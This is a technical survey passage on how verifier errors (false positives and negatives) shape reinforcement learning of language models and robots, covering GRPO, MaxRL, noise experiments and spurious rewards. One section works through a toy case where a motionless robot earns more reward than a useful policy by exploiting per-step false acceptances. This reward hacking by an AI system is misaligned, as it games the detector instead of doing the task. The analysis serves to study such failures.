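Precision can stay high on hard problems, even when right answers with faulty reasoning count as false positives. In a hand check of solutions to competition mathematics problems, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. On the simpler school problems of GSM8K, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that more than 90% of the graded solutions were sound, even for problems that the model rarely got right. At a base rate of 10%, a precision of 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 81, which is possible if only about one in a hundred attempts with faulty reasoning reaches the right number.

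### Why low precision need not ruin training

At a base rate of 1%, 85% of the attempts that our detector accepts are failures, so a policy that copies them copies mostly failures. The accepted set is still much better than the unfiltered attempts, 99% of which were failures, because the detector removed 95% of the failures and only 10% of the successes.

Suppose the policy copies the accepted attempts perfectly, in the proportions in which they occur. Its new base rate is then the old precision, so each round of filtered imitation multiplies the odds of success by the likelihood ratio. After *n* rounds,

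$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\right)^n$$

| Start | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 76.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24.5% | 85.4% | 99.1% |

If success starts out ten times as rare, the policy falls behind by less than one round. Only the ratio of TPR to FPR affects how fast the policy improves. A detector with a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.025 would also multiply the odds by 18. It would miss more than half of the successes and accept half as many attempts, but the policy would improve just as much each round.

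*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the original success rate. If the policy perfectly copies the attempts the detector accepts, its success rate rises by this amount in one round. For our detector, the gain is 14 percentage points when the original success rate is 1%, peaks at 62 points near 19%, and falls to 9 points at 90%. The first round on a hard task therefore looks disappointing even when the process is working.

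This result holds only if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and there are real successes to copy. If the policy makes 1,000 attempts at a base rate of 0.1%, there is a 41% chance that the accepted set contains about 50 failures and no successes. A policy that copies that set perfectly has zero odds of success, and no later round can raise them.

The error rates must also be the same for every kind of attempt and in every round. If the detector always accepts one kind of failure, filtering can make that failure more common. The rates may also change between rounds. If a policy's development followed the range of models that Iyengar tested, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 67 to about 3, so each round would still help, but much less.

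Fresh attempts matter too. Aksu shows that *k* verifiers with independent errors multiply the odds *k* times, even when they all judge the same answer. But getting more opinions on one answer often doesn't have this effect, because the same answer tends to fool many judges. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges slightly lowered the likelihood ratio, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised it by about 40%.

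Perfect copying is the least realistic assumption. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own programs, one per problem, and tested it on 105 new problems.

| Training programs | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% |
| Programs that passed HardTests | 36.0% |
| Programs chosen at random | 32.8% |
| Programs that failed HardTests | 34.0% |

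Training on accepted programs gave better results than training on the others, but all three trained versions scored below the original model. With only 105 problems, a gap of two or three points may be due to chance. Still, training clearly did not make the model as accurate as the examples it copied.

How training uses the verdicts also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that had no answer keys and treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct. The researchers added a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39%. When they used its verdicts to give some votes extra weight, the trained models beat those trained on plain majority votes in all 15 comparisons. When they used the same verifier to discard answers, performance got worse.

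### Methods that give rare successes extra weight

Some training methods deliberately learn more from a success when successes are rare. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one called MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate. MaxRL approximately maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, so raising a task from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 40% to 80%. In practice, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by that mean. If the detector accepts *K* of *N* attempts, the advantages are

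$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{N-K}{K}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -1$$

When the detector accepts one of 16 attempts, MaxRL gives that attempt a weight of +15. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation instead of the mean, gives it +3.87, and a method that only subtracts the mean gives it +0.94. When the detector accepts eight of the 16, each accepted attempt gets +1, +1 and +0.5 respectively. So MaxRL gives a lone acceptance 15 times as much weight as one of eight, compared with about four times for GRPO and about twice for mean subtraction.

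A lone acceptance usually comes from a hard task, which is where precision is lowest. The earlier example with hard, medium and easy tasks shows how much this can matter. If groups are large, the accepted attempts at a task with acceptance rate *q* get a total weight proportional to *q*(1 − *q*) under mean subtraction, √(*q*(1 − *q*)) under GRPO and 1 − *q* under MaxRL. The rejected attempts get the same total with the opposite sign. Multiplying by the share of mistaken verdicts in each group of tasks gives this result:

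| Method | Share of positive weight on false positives | Share of negative weight on false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | 13% | 21% |
| GRPO | 20% | 21% |
| MaxRL | 50% | 9% |

With the same detector and the same attempts, half of MaxRL's positive weight goes to failed attempts. MaxRL is less exposed to false negatives because it gives little weight to easy tasks. These shares do not measure harm directly, since random false credit may fall on many different failures that push the policy in different directions.

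Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, but they assumed the rewards were correct. Those experiments probably contained few false positives, because rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers. If a detector often accepts failures, the extra weight MaxRL gives hard tasks could become a disadvantage.

The only evidence on this is preliminary and comes from a Stanford student project. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. They flipped 10% of the verdicts at random during training, then used correct verdicts to test the model. The share of problems solved on one attempt fell from 51.3% to 29.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%. Each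 figure comes from a single training run. Because the flips created both false positives and false negatives, these runs do not show how much of the decline came from false positives.

Budianu and Bejar also flipped some of the verdicts on recorded attempts and calculated how much of MaxRL's weight would go to false positives. The share was 4.5% with 1% of verdicts flipped and 30.8% with 10% flipped. In a toy problem with 48 tasks and 12 possible actions, they compared MaxRL with RLOO, a method that doesn't put extra weight on rare successes. Flipping 20% of the verdicts cut RLOO's success rate from 89% to 70% and MaxRL's from 67% to 25%. On the hardest tasks, MaxRL's success rate fell from 51% to 7%.

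The language-model experiment also tested giving less weight, early in training, to groups with few acceptances. With 10% of verdicts flipped, this raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 29.8% to 41.9%. With correct verdicts, it made almost no difference (51.0% against 51.3%).

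## What do random errors do to training?

Random errors mainly slow learning. They don't change which policy earns the most reward, as long as the detector accepts successes more often than failures and gives one verdict per attempt. In theory, a policy trained with random errors should therefore end up as good as one trained on correct verdicts. In practice, it often ends up worse because training stops too early or penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point.

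### The expected reward

With random errors, a success earns TPR on average and a failure earns FPR. Let $r^*$ be the oracle reward for an attempt, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since TPR = FPR + *J*, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J \cdot r^*$$

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this formula. Averaged over all of a policy's attempts, the formula gives FPR + *J* × *s*, the acceptance rate from earlier. With the detector from the first example (TPR 85%, FPR 10%), a policy that succeeds 20% of the time receives an average reward of 0.25 per attempt, and one that succeeds 60% of the time receives 0.55. The better policy still receives more, but the gap is 0.30 instead of the 0.40 an error-free detector would give.

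At *J* = 0, every policy earns the same average reward, and below 0 the policy that always fails earns the most.

The error rates must be the same for every attempt at a task, but they can differ between tasks. Suppose *J* is 0.9 for opening drawers and 0.3 for stacking cups. A policy that can master both tasks still gets the most reward by doing so. But an extra success at opening drawers adds three times as much reward as one at stacking cups, so if the network is too small to master both, training will favor drawers.

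Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues show that if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, random errors shrink the expected update to exactly *J* times its normal size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the factor becomes

$$J \cdot \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where *q* is the acceptance rate. For the same detector, this is 0.75 on a task with a base rate of 50%, 0.69 at 20% and 0.24 at 1%. On very hard tasks, GRPO therefore loses about three quarters of its learning signal to a detector that costs it only a quarter on medium ones.

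### When verdicts arrive at every step

The argument can fail for a robot whose detector checks for success throughout the attempt. Suppose a robot has 50 steps to pick up a cup, the detector gives a verdict after each step, and the first acceptance ends the episode with a reward of 1. One policy reaches for the cup at step 10. It picks the cup up 60% of the time and otherwise knocks it off the table, which also ends the episode. Another policy never moves. With the error rates above, their expected rewards are:

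| Policy | One verdict at the end | A verdict at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the cup (60% success) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Never moves (0% success) | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The detector has 50 chances to wrongly accept the motionless robot, and the probability that it rejects the robot every time is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. So the useless policy earns more reward, even though *J* is 0.75.

A similar problem arises if the episode continues after an acceptance and the rewards add up. The expected total is then FPR × (number of steps) + *J* × (number of steps at which the task is done). The policy that reaches for the cup earns 10 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.45, while the motionless one earns 50 × 0.10 = 5. With a single verdict, the FPR term was a constant that made no difference, but here it grows with the number of steps and so favors long episodes. If every episode had the same length, the term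 would be the same for all policies and would again make no difference.

These numbers are based on the assumption that errors are random and independent at each step. A real classifier will give nearly the same output each time for a motionless scene, so waiting would earn reward less often, mostly in scenes that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### How quickly wrong answers disappear

Language models usually get one verdict per finished answer, so the simple formula applies. Rad and colleagues use it to predict how training unfolds. They treat a whole answer as a single choice among a limited number of ways to solve the problem. Let *b* = 1 − *s* be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ be the standard deviation of the verdicts.

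The average advantage is (TPR − *q*)/σ for a right answer and (FPR − *q*)/σ for a wrong one, a difference of *J*/σ. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong answer, *b* then changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [b(1-b)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The factor *b*(1 − *b*) appears twice for two separate reasons. The policy learns little from comparing answers when almost all of them are right or almost all are wrong. Also, a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the network's parameters change. With several right and wrong answers, the equation gains another positive factor, which affects the speed but not the direction.

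Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines what happens:

- If *J* > 0, wrong answers become rarer and *b* falls toward 0.
- If *J* = 0, *b* has no systematic direction and only drifts with the luck of the sample.
- If *J* < 0, wrong answers take over and *b* rises toward 1.

As with filtered imitation, a policy that never finds a right answer can't improve, even with a perfect detector.

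Flipping a quarter of all verdicts at random gives *J* = 0.5. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long at this value. The equation implies a somewhat larger delay, especially on hard problems. Getting from 10% to 90% success takes 2.4 times as many updates as with correct verdicts, and getting from 1% to 50% takes 4.9 times as many.

Many training systems also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) In Rad and colleagues' equation, the penalty adds a pull back toward the starting value *b*₀:

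$$-\beta \, b(1-b)\left[\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}\right]$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. The pull gets stronger as the policy improves, until it balances the push from the reward. With a positive *J*, *b* settles somewhere between 0 and *b*₀, and more training doesn't move it any further. A detector with more random errors gives a weaker push, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

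El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly different model of GRPO. With a fixed penalty and a positive *J*, the policy always ends up better than it started but strictly worse than it would have with correct verdicts. For example, if a policy starts at 20% success and a quarter of the detector's verdicts are flipped, their formula gives a final success rate of 41% instead of 68% when β = 1, but more than 99.9% with or without the errors when β = 0.1. The KL penalty can therefore make the harm from random errors permanent, but in this model the loss is large only when the penalty is strong.

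### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They trained it on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps (two passes through the data), using GRPO with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random during training. They measured pass@1, the share of problems solved on one attempt, on 594 other problems without flipping any verdicts. Each figure is an average over five runs.

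| *J* | FPR | FNR | Pass@1 after training | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 (no errors) | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

Accuracy rose when *J* was positive, barely changed when *J* was zero and collapsed when *J* was negative. At *J* = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on which error was more common. This is good evidence that the sign of *J* determines whether training raises or lowers accuracy.

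The experiment doesn't show that all policies trained with a positive *J* end up equally good. At *J* = 0.7, the policy was still 2.2 points behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say their runs are too short to determine where it would have ended up.

The collapse at *J* = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. At the original model's success rate, the equation predicts a decline about one fifteenth as fast as learning from correct verdicts. Rad and colleagues suspect that the answers grew too long. Their training software gives a reward of zero to answers that exceed the length limit, which would add false negatives and push *J* down further.

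### Why other experiments disagree

Some researchers have found that training tolerates a lot of noise, while others found that noise does serious damage. Their results differ largely because they flipped different success labels and used different training methods.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the most striking tolerance of random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the verdicts on a random 40% of questions, so *J* was 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped 50% of verdicts, which makes *J* 0, training collapsed.

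But most of this improvement didn't require correct verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". It reached 70.2%, a gain of 65 points, before its answers became so long that they were cut off. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how much damage wrong verdicts do. Tolerance of wrong verdicts also depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with verdicts flipped on only 30% of questions, whereas the theory predicts slower learning at that rate.

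It also matters whether errors affect a whole group of attempts or individual ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In their main experiment, they flipped all the verdicts in a group together. Without flips, Qwen3 8B's average reward rose from 0.487 to 0.890. It finished within one point of that with up to 20% of groups flipped, and two points lower with 30%. But the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

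Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average update is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, which is 0.6 at 20% flips. If all the attempts in a group failed, flipping them together still gives them all the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Flipping rewards individually can mark only some of those failures as successes, and GRPO then reinforces wrong answers.

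Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of flips at a rate of 10%. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, measured with correct verdicts:

| Model | No flips | Whole groups flipped | Individual attempts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.835 |

Both models did worse with individual flips, although these results come from only one or two runs per model. Lv and colleagues had assumed that individual flips would only slow training and hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for badly formatted answers, so some of the improvement under noise may have come from learning the format.

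El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual verdicts and found much larger losses. The table gives the final accuracy of some of their models, which they trained with a method that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. MATH contains competition problems like those in MATH-500.

| Model and test | No errors | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
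| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

*J* alone can't explain these results, since the same error rates lowered one model's score by 27 points and another's by almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi point to three features of the training: it ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, included a KL penalty, and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of each word. Restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points in a short test. The fixed number of passes probably matters more than the KL penalty, unless the penalty was strong. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, used no KL penalty, and their scores had leveled off within 150 steps, so models that learned more slowly had time to catch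 up.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied non-random errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys containing wrong answers that the model itself had produced. On a problem with a wrong key, TPR is 0, so *J* can't be positive. The model also tends to repeat the wrong answer in the key. When every key was wrong, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys.

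Accuracy fell steadily as wrong answer keys became more common, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Random flips can average out over repeated attempts if they are redrawn each time, but a wrong key produces the same error every time. Even so, a model trained entirely on wrong keys did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It may have learned wrong answers to the training problems without forgetting how to solve others.

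Zhu and Kang also corrected the human labeling errors in the sample of database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. So their word "destructive" applies to persistent errors in the answer key, and doesn't contradict the finding that training can tolerate many random flips.

It is still uncertain whether random errors leave the final result unchanged without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors mostly slowed training in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, but one model finished with lower performance when the detector rejected half of its successes.

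### Gains from random rewards

One finding seems to contradict the theory. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so *J* was 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition exam.

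Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates in both directions may therefore favor what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes reasoning in computer code, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

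Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning, which would explain why the gains shrink on a newer exam. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model hadn't seen.

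*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The paper attributes the gains to the model's strength, because a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that neither memorization nor model strength is a complete explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorized, and two versions of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of general pretraining and solved 2.5% of the problems. The other had just begun training on more specialized data and solved 13.5%. Both versions were trained on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set.

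| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues think random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses. In another test, they replaced the problems with random text. A version from further into the specialized training started at 20.5% and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

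The results varied widely between runs. The later version's best run on the earlier version's answers reached 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts random drift at *J* = 0, but it treats each problem separately. In a real network, reinforcing one habit by chance can change the answers to thousands of problems at once. If the model already has a useful habit but rarely applies it, a lucky run can improve the model a great deal.

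These gains make experiments on noise harder to interpret, because a model that improves with random rewards could improve under a noisy detector even if the detector's verdicts were useless. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Rad and colleagues also used a Qwen model, but their run at *J* = 0 gained only 0.6 points, so most of the 5.8-point gain at *J* = 0.7 must have come from the verdicts.

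## When do random false positives cost more than random false negatives?

In group-relative training, random false positives should do more harm than random false negatives while the policy fails most of its attempts at a task, and less harm once it usually succeeds. Rad and colleagues published a formula that implies this, although they do not draw the conclusion. Most experiments that compare the two errors found false positives worse. One study reports the opposite, but its results are less clear than its summary suggests.

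### The same *J* can give different signals

In GRPO, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This gap is the learning signal. The denominator is the standard deviation of the verdicts, which depends on the acceptance rate *q*, so two detectors with the same *J* can give different signals.

Suppose one detector rejects 10% of successes and accepts no failures, while another accepts 10% of failures and rejects no successes. Both have a *J* of 0.9. Putting their acceptance rates into the formula gives these signals:

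| Base rate | No errors | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 9.53 | 2.89 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 2.29 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 3.14 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 2.89 | 9.53 |

At a base rate of 1%, false negatives barely weaken the signal, but false positives remove 71% of it. At 99% the effects are reversed, and at 50% they are equal.

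When 1% of attempts succeed, the first detector accepts 0.9% of all attempts and the second accepts 10.9%. GRPO gives rare verdicts a large weight, but the second detector's acceptances are no longer rare, and only 9% of them are real successes. When 99% of attempts succeed, false negatives cause the same problem for rejections, because wrongly rejected successes outnumber the few real failures.

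The crossover is at 50% for every positive *J* below 1, as long as each detector makes only one kind of error. The variance of the verdicts, *q*(1 − *q*), is larger with false positives than with false negatives by

$$J(1-J)(1-2s)$$

This is positive when the base rate *s* is below 50% and negative when it is above. By the same symmetry, a policy that climbed from 1% to 99% would need the same number of updates with either detector. False positives would slow it more early in training, and false negatives would slow it more later. Many real runs start low and stop well short of 99%, so they spend more of their climb in the range where false positives slow learning more.

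The asymmetry comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, false positives and false negatives weaken the average update equally, although false positives on hard tasks still add random updates toward wrong answers.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, points out that Adam, a common optimizer, cancels any uniform rescaling of the updates. If every task lost the same share of its signal, Adam would make up for much of the lost signal. But it cannot restore the balance between tasks. In the example above, false positives leave 29% of the signal on tasks with a base rate of 1% and 95% on tasks at 99%, so training shifts toward tasks the policy can already do, whereas false negatives shift it toward the hard ones.

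### Small groups narrow the gap

The formula assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, a lone acceptance can't get an advantage above 2.65, however rare acceptances are. For groups of any size, the signal is

$$J \cdot \frac{\text{average standard deviation within a group}}{q(1-q)}$$

where groups with uniform verdicts count as zero. With groups of eight and a base rate of 1%, the signal is 2.61 without errors, 2.35 with the false negatives and 2.07 with the false positives. The false positives are still worse, but the signal with false negatives is now only 13% stronger, instead of more than three times as strong. The two errors should therefore differ most in training with large groups.

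### An equal-*J* comparison on Python problems

Rad and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in their unit-test experiment. Two of their settings had a *J* of 0.3. In one, the detector rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no incorrect ones. In the other, it accepted 70% of incorrect programs and rejected no correct ones. The policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After training, it solved 16.0% with false negatives and 14.6% with false positives, averaged over five runs.

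The formula predicts this direction for a low base rate. Treating every problem as if it had a base rate of 12.8% also allows a rough check of the size. The calculated columns below give the signal at the start of training, and the last column gives the actual improvement, all as percentages of the value with correct verdicts.

| Errors | *J* | Calculated, very large groups | Calculated, groups of eight | Actual improvement |
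|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 20%, FNR 10% | 0.7 | 52% | 61% | 73% |
| FNR 70% only | 0.3 | 52% | 33% | 40% |
| FPR 70% only | 0.3 | 23% | 27% | 23% |

The first two settings should have done equally well with very large groups. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, and the two settings did not do equally well. The calculation for groups of eight correctly predicts the order of all three settings. With 70% false negatives, the detector would reject all eight attempts in 73% of groups, compared with 33% for a perfect detector. Small groups therefore make a high false-negative rate considerably more harmful than the simple formula implies, though still less harmful than false positives at this base rate.

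This is only a rough check, because real problems have very different base rates and improvement need not be proportional to the initial signal. The two errors also differed by only 1.4 points.

### Near convergence, false negatives should cost more

Rad and colleagues give a theoretical argument for their result, but the argument supports the opposite conclusion. They calculate how the share of wrong answers, *b*, shrinks late in training, when the policy is almost always right.

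If the detector makes no false negatives, it accepts nearly everything at this stage. The standard deviation of the verdicts then shrinks along with *b*, which strengthens the signal. Solving their equation gives

$$b \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2}$$

where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate. With false negatives, the detector keeps rejecting some successes even when the policy is perfect, so the standard deviation levels off at $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}$. The result is

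$$b \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t}$$

Cutting the remaining error to a tenth requires multiplying total training by about 3.2 without false negatives and by 10 with them. Rad and colleagues cite these rates to support their finding that false negatives were easier to tolerate, but the rates make false negatives the more harmful error near convergence. Their policies never got near convergence, since even the one trained on correct verdicts solved only 20.8% of the validation problems, so the low base rate explains their result better.

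Avoiding false negatives also helps less in practice than the two rates suggest. In a group of eight, a lone rejection gets a signal no stronger than −2.65, so the signal can't keep growing as failures become rarer. Eventually the error falls as 1/*t* even without false negatives, though somewhat faster than with them.

### Other experiments that found false positives worse

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports another comparison at equal *J*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. It reports the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with three runs per setting.

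| Error added | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2% | −0.2 points |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8% | −0.6 |
| 5% false positives | 47.6% | −0.8 |
| 10% false positives | 46.8% | −1.6 |

False positives did more harm than false negatives at both rates, including under a second training method that encourages variety among accepted answers. The losses are small, so their exact ratio means little.

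If every training problem had a base rate near 50%, the formula would predict almost equal losses from false positives and false negatives. But the average can also be near 50% when the model nearly always fails many of the problems and nearly always solves many others. False positives would then slow learning on the hard problems, and false negatives would slow it on the easy ones. The two errors may still affect the final score differently, because the model has much more accuracy to gain on a problem it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves 99% of the time.

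Lin and colleagues expected in 2019 that false positives would be worse, and they tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to a target position. They used DDPG, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and prefers actions with high estimates. They also used goal relabeling, which turns failed attempts into examples of success by treating a position the robot actually reached as if it had been the target. They randomly flipped either some of the positive rewards, creating false negatives, or some of the negative ones, creating false positives. The robot learned the task even with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose.

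The formula above doesn't apply to this experiment, which didn't use group-relative training. Two features of the experiment probably made false positives more harmful relative to false negatives. The robot received a reward after every step, so each attempt offered many chances for a false positive. Relabeling can also produce so many examples of success that losing most of them does little harm.

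Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. The robot got a positive reward only if its camera image matched the goal image exactly, which practically never happens on its own. In about 45% of the training samples, they replaced the goal image with the image the robot had just reached, so the reward was positive and correct. They also discarded samples with a negative reward if the estimated future reward was very high, because this made the negative reward suspect. Robots trained this way performed about as well as robots trained with the true positions of the objects, including on a task that involved pushing a rope into shape. The extreme false negative rate was harmless here because replacing goal images provided another source of correct positive rewards, which ordinary GRPO lacks.

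### Errors in self-rewarding

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors in self-rewarding, where a model trains without an answer key. It mostly uses a method that treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct.

A controlled experiment on arithmetic added errors to correct verdicts, keeping the total share of wrong verdicts fixed while changing the mix. Final accuracy rose as the mix moved from false positives toward false negatives. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error type, because the same share of wrong verdicts can give a different *J*. Suppose 10% of all verdicts are wrong and the policy succeeds 80% of the time. If all the errors are false negatives, the detector rejects one success in eight and *J* is 0.875. If all are false positives, it accepts half of the failures and *J* is 0.5. At the model's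 starting accuracy of 41.5%, *J* is instead lower for false negatives (0.76) than for false positives (0.83). As the model improves, it fails less often, so the same number of false positives is a larger fraction of its failures and *J* falls.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues let the model reward itself and used an answer key to correct some of the verdicts.

| Verdicts corrected | Final accuracy |
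|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped about as much as correcting every false negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems that false positives are worse, because the two errors are linked in this method. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and the model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The method accepts the five 12s and rejects the two 15s. Correcting the false positives leaves all eight answers rejected, so the group gives GRPO no training signal and the two false negatives do no harm. Correcting the false negatives instead leaves seven answers accepted, five of them wrong.

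Correcting all false positives therefore disables every misleading group. That explains how the model could reach 96.0% with its false negatives uncorrected, slightly above the 93.2% that Tan and colleagues report for training with an answer key. Misleading groups also contain at least as many false positives as false negatives, because their most common answer is wrong. The experiment shows which errors to fix first in self-rewarding, but it provides little evidence about random errors, because the policy itself produces the wrong answers that win the vote. Egashira and colleagues found that the effect of exploitable errors like these depends heavily on how often the policy shows the rewarded behavior at the start of training.

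### The study that found the opposite

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, conclude that false negatives reduce accuracy faster than false positives. In this workshop paper, they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They varied each error rate from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points and used groups of 8, 16 and 32. That makes 108 combinations per model, with one run each. They then fitted a curve to the results. For the larger model's final accuracy, it is

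$$0.508 + 0.565x + 0.577p - 0.936x^2 - 1.052p^2 - 1.978xp + 0.0344\log_2 r$$

where *x* is the false positive rate, *p* is the false negative rate and *r* is the group size.

The curve gives little evidence that the two types of error differ in their effects. The coefficients of *x* and *p* are almost the same, those of *x*² and *p*² are close, and the coefficient of *xp* is about twice that of either squared term. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on *x* + *p*, which is 1 − *J*. If anything, this supports the view that *J* matters much more than the type of error.

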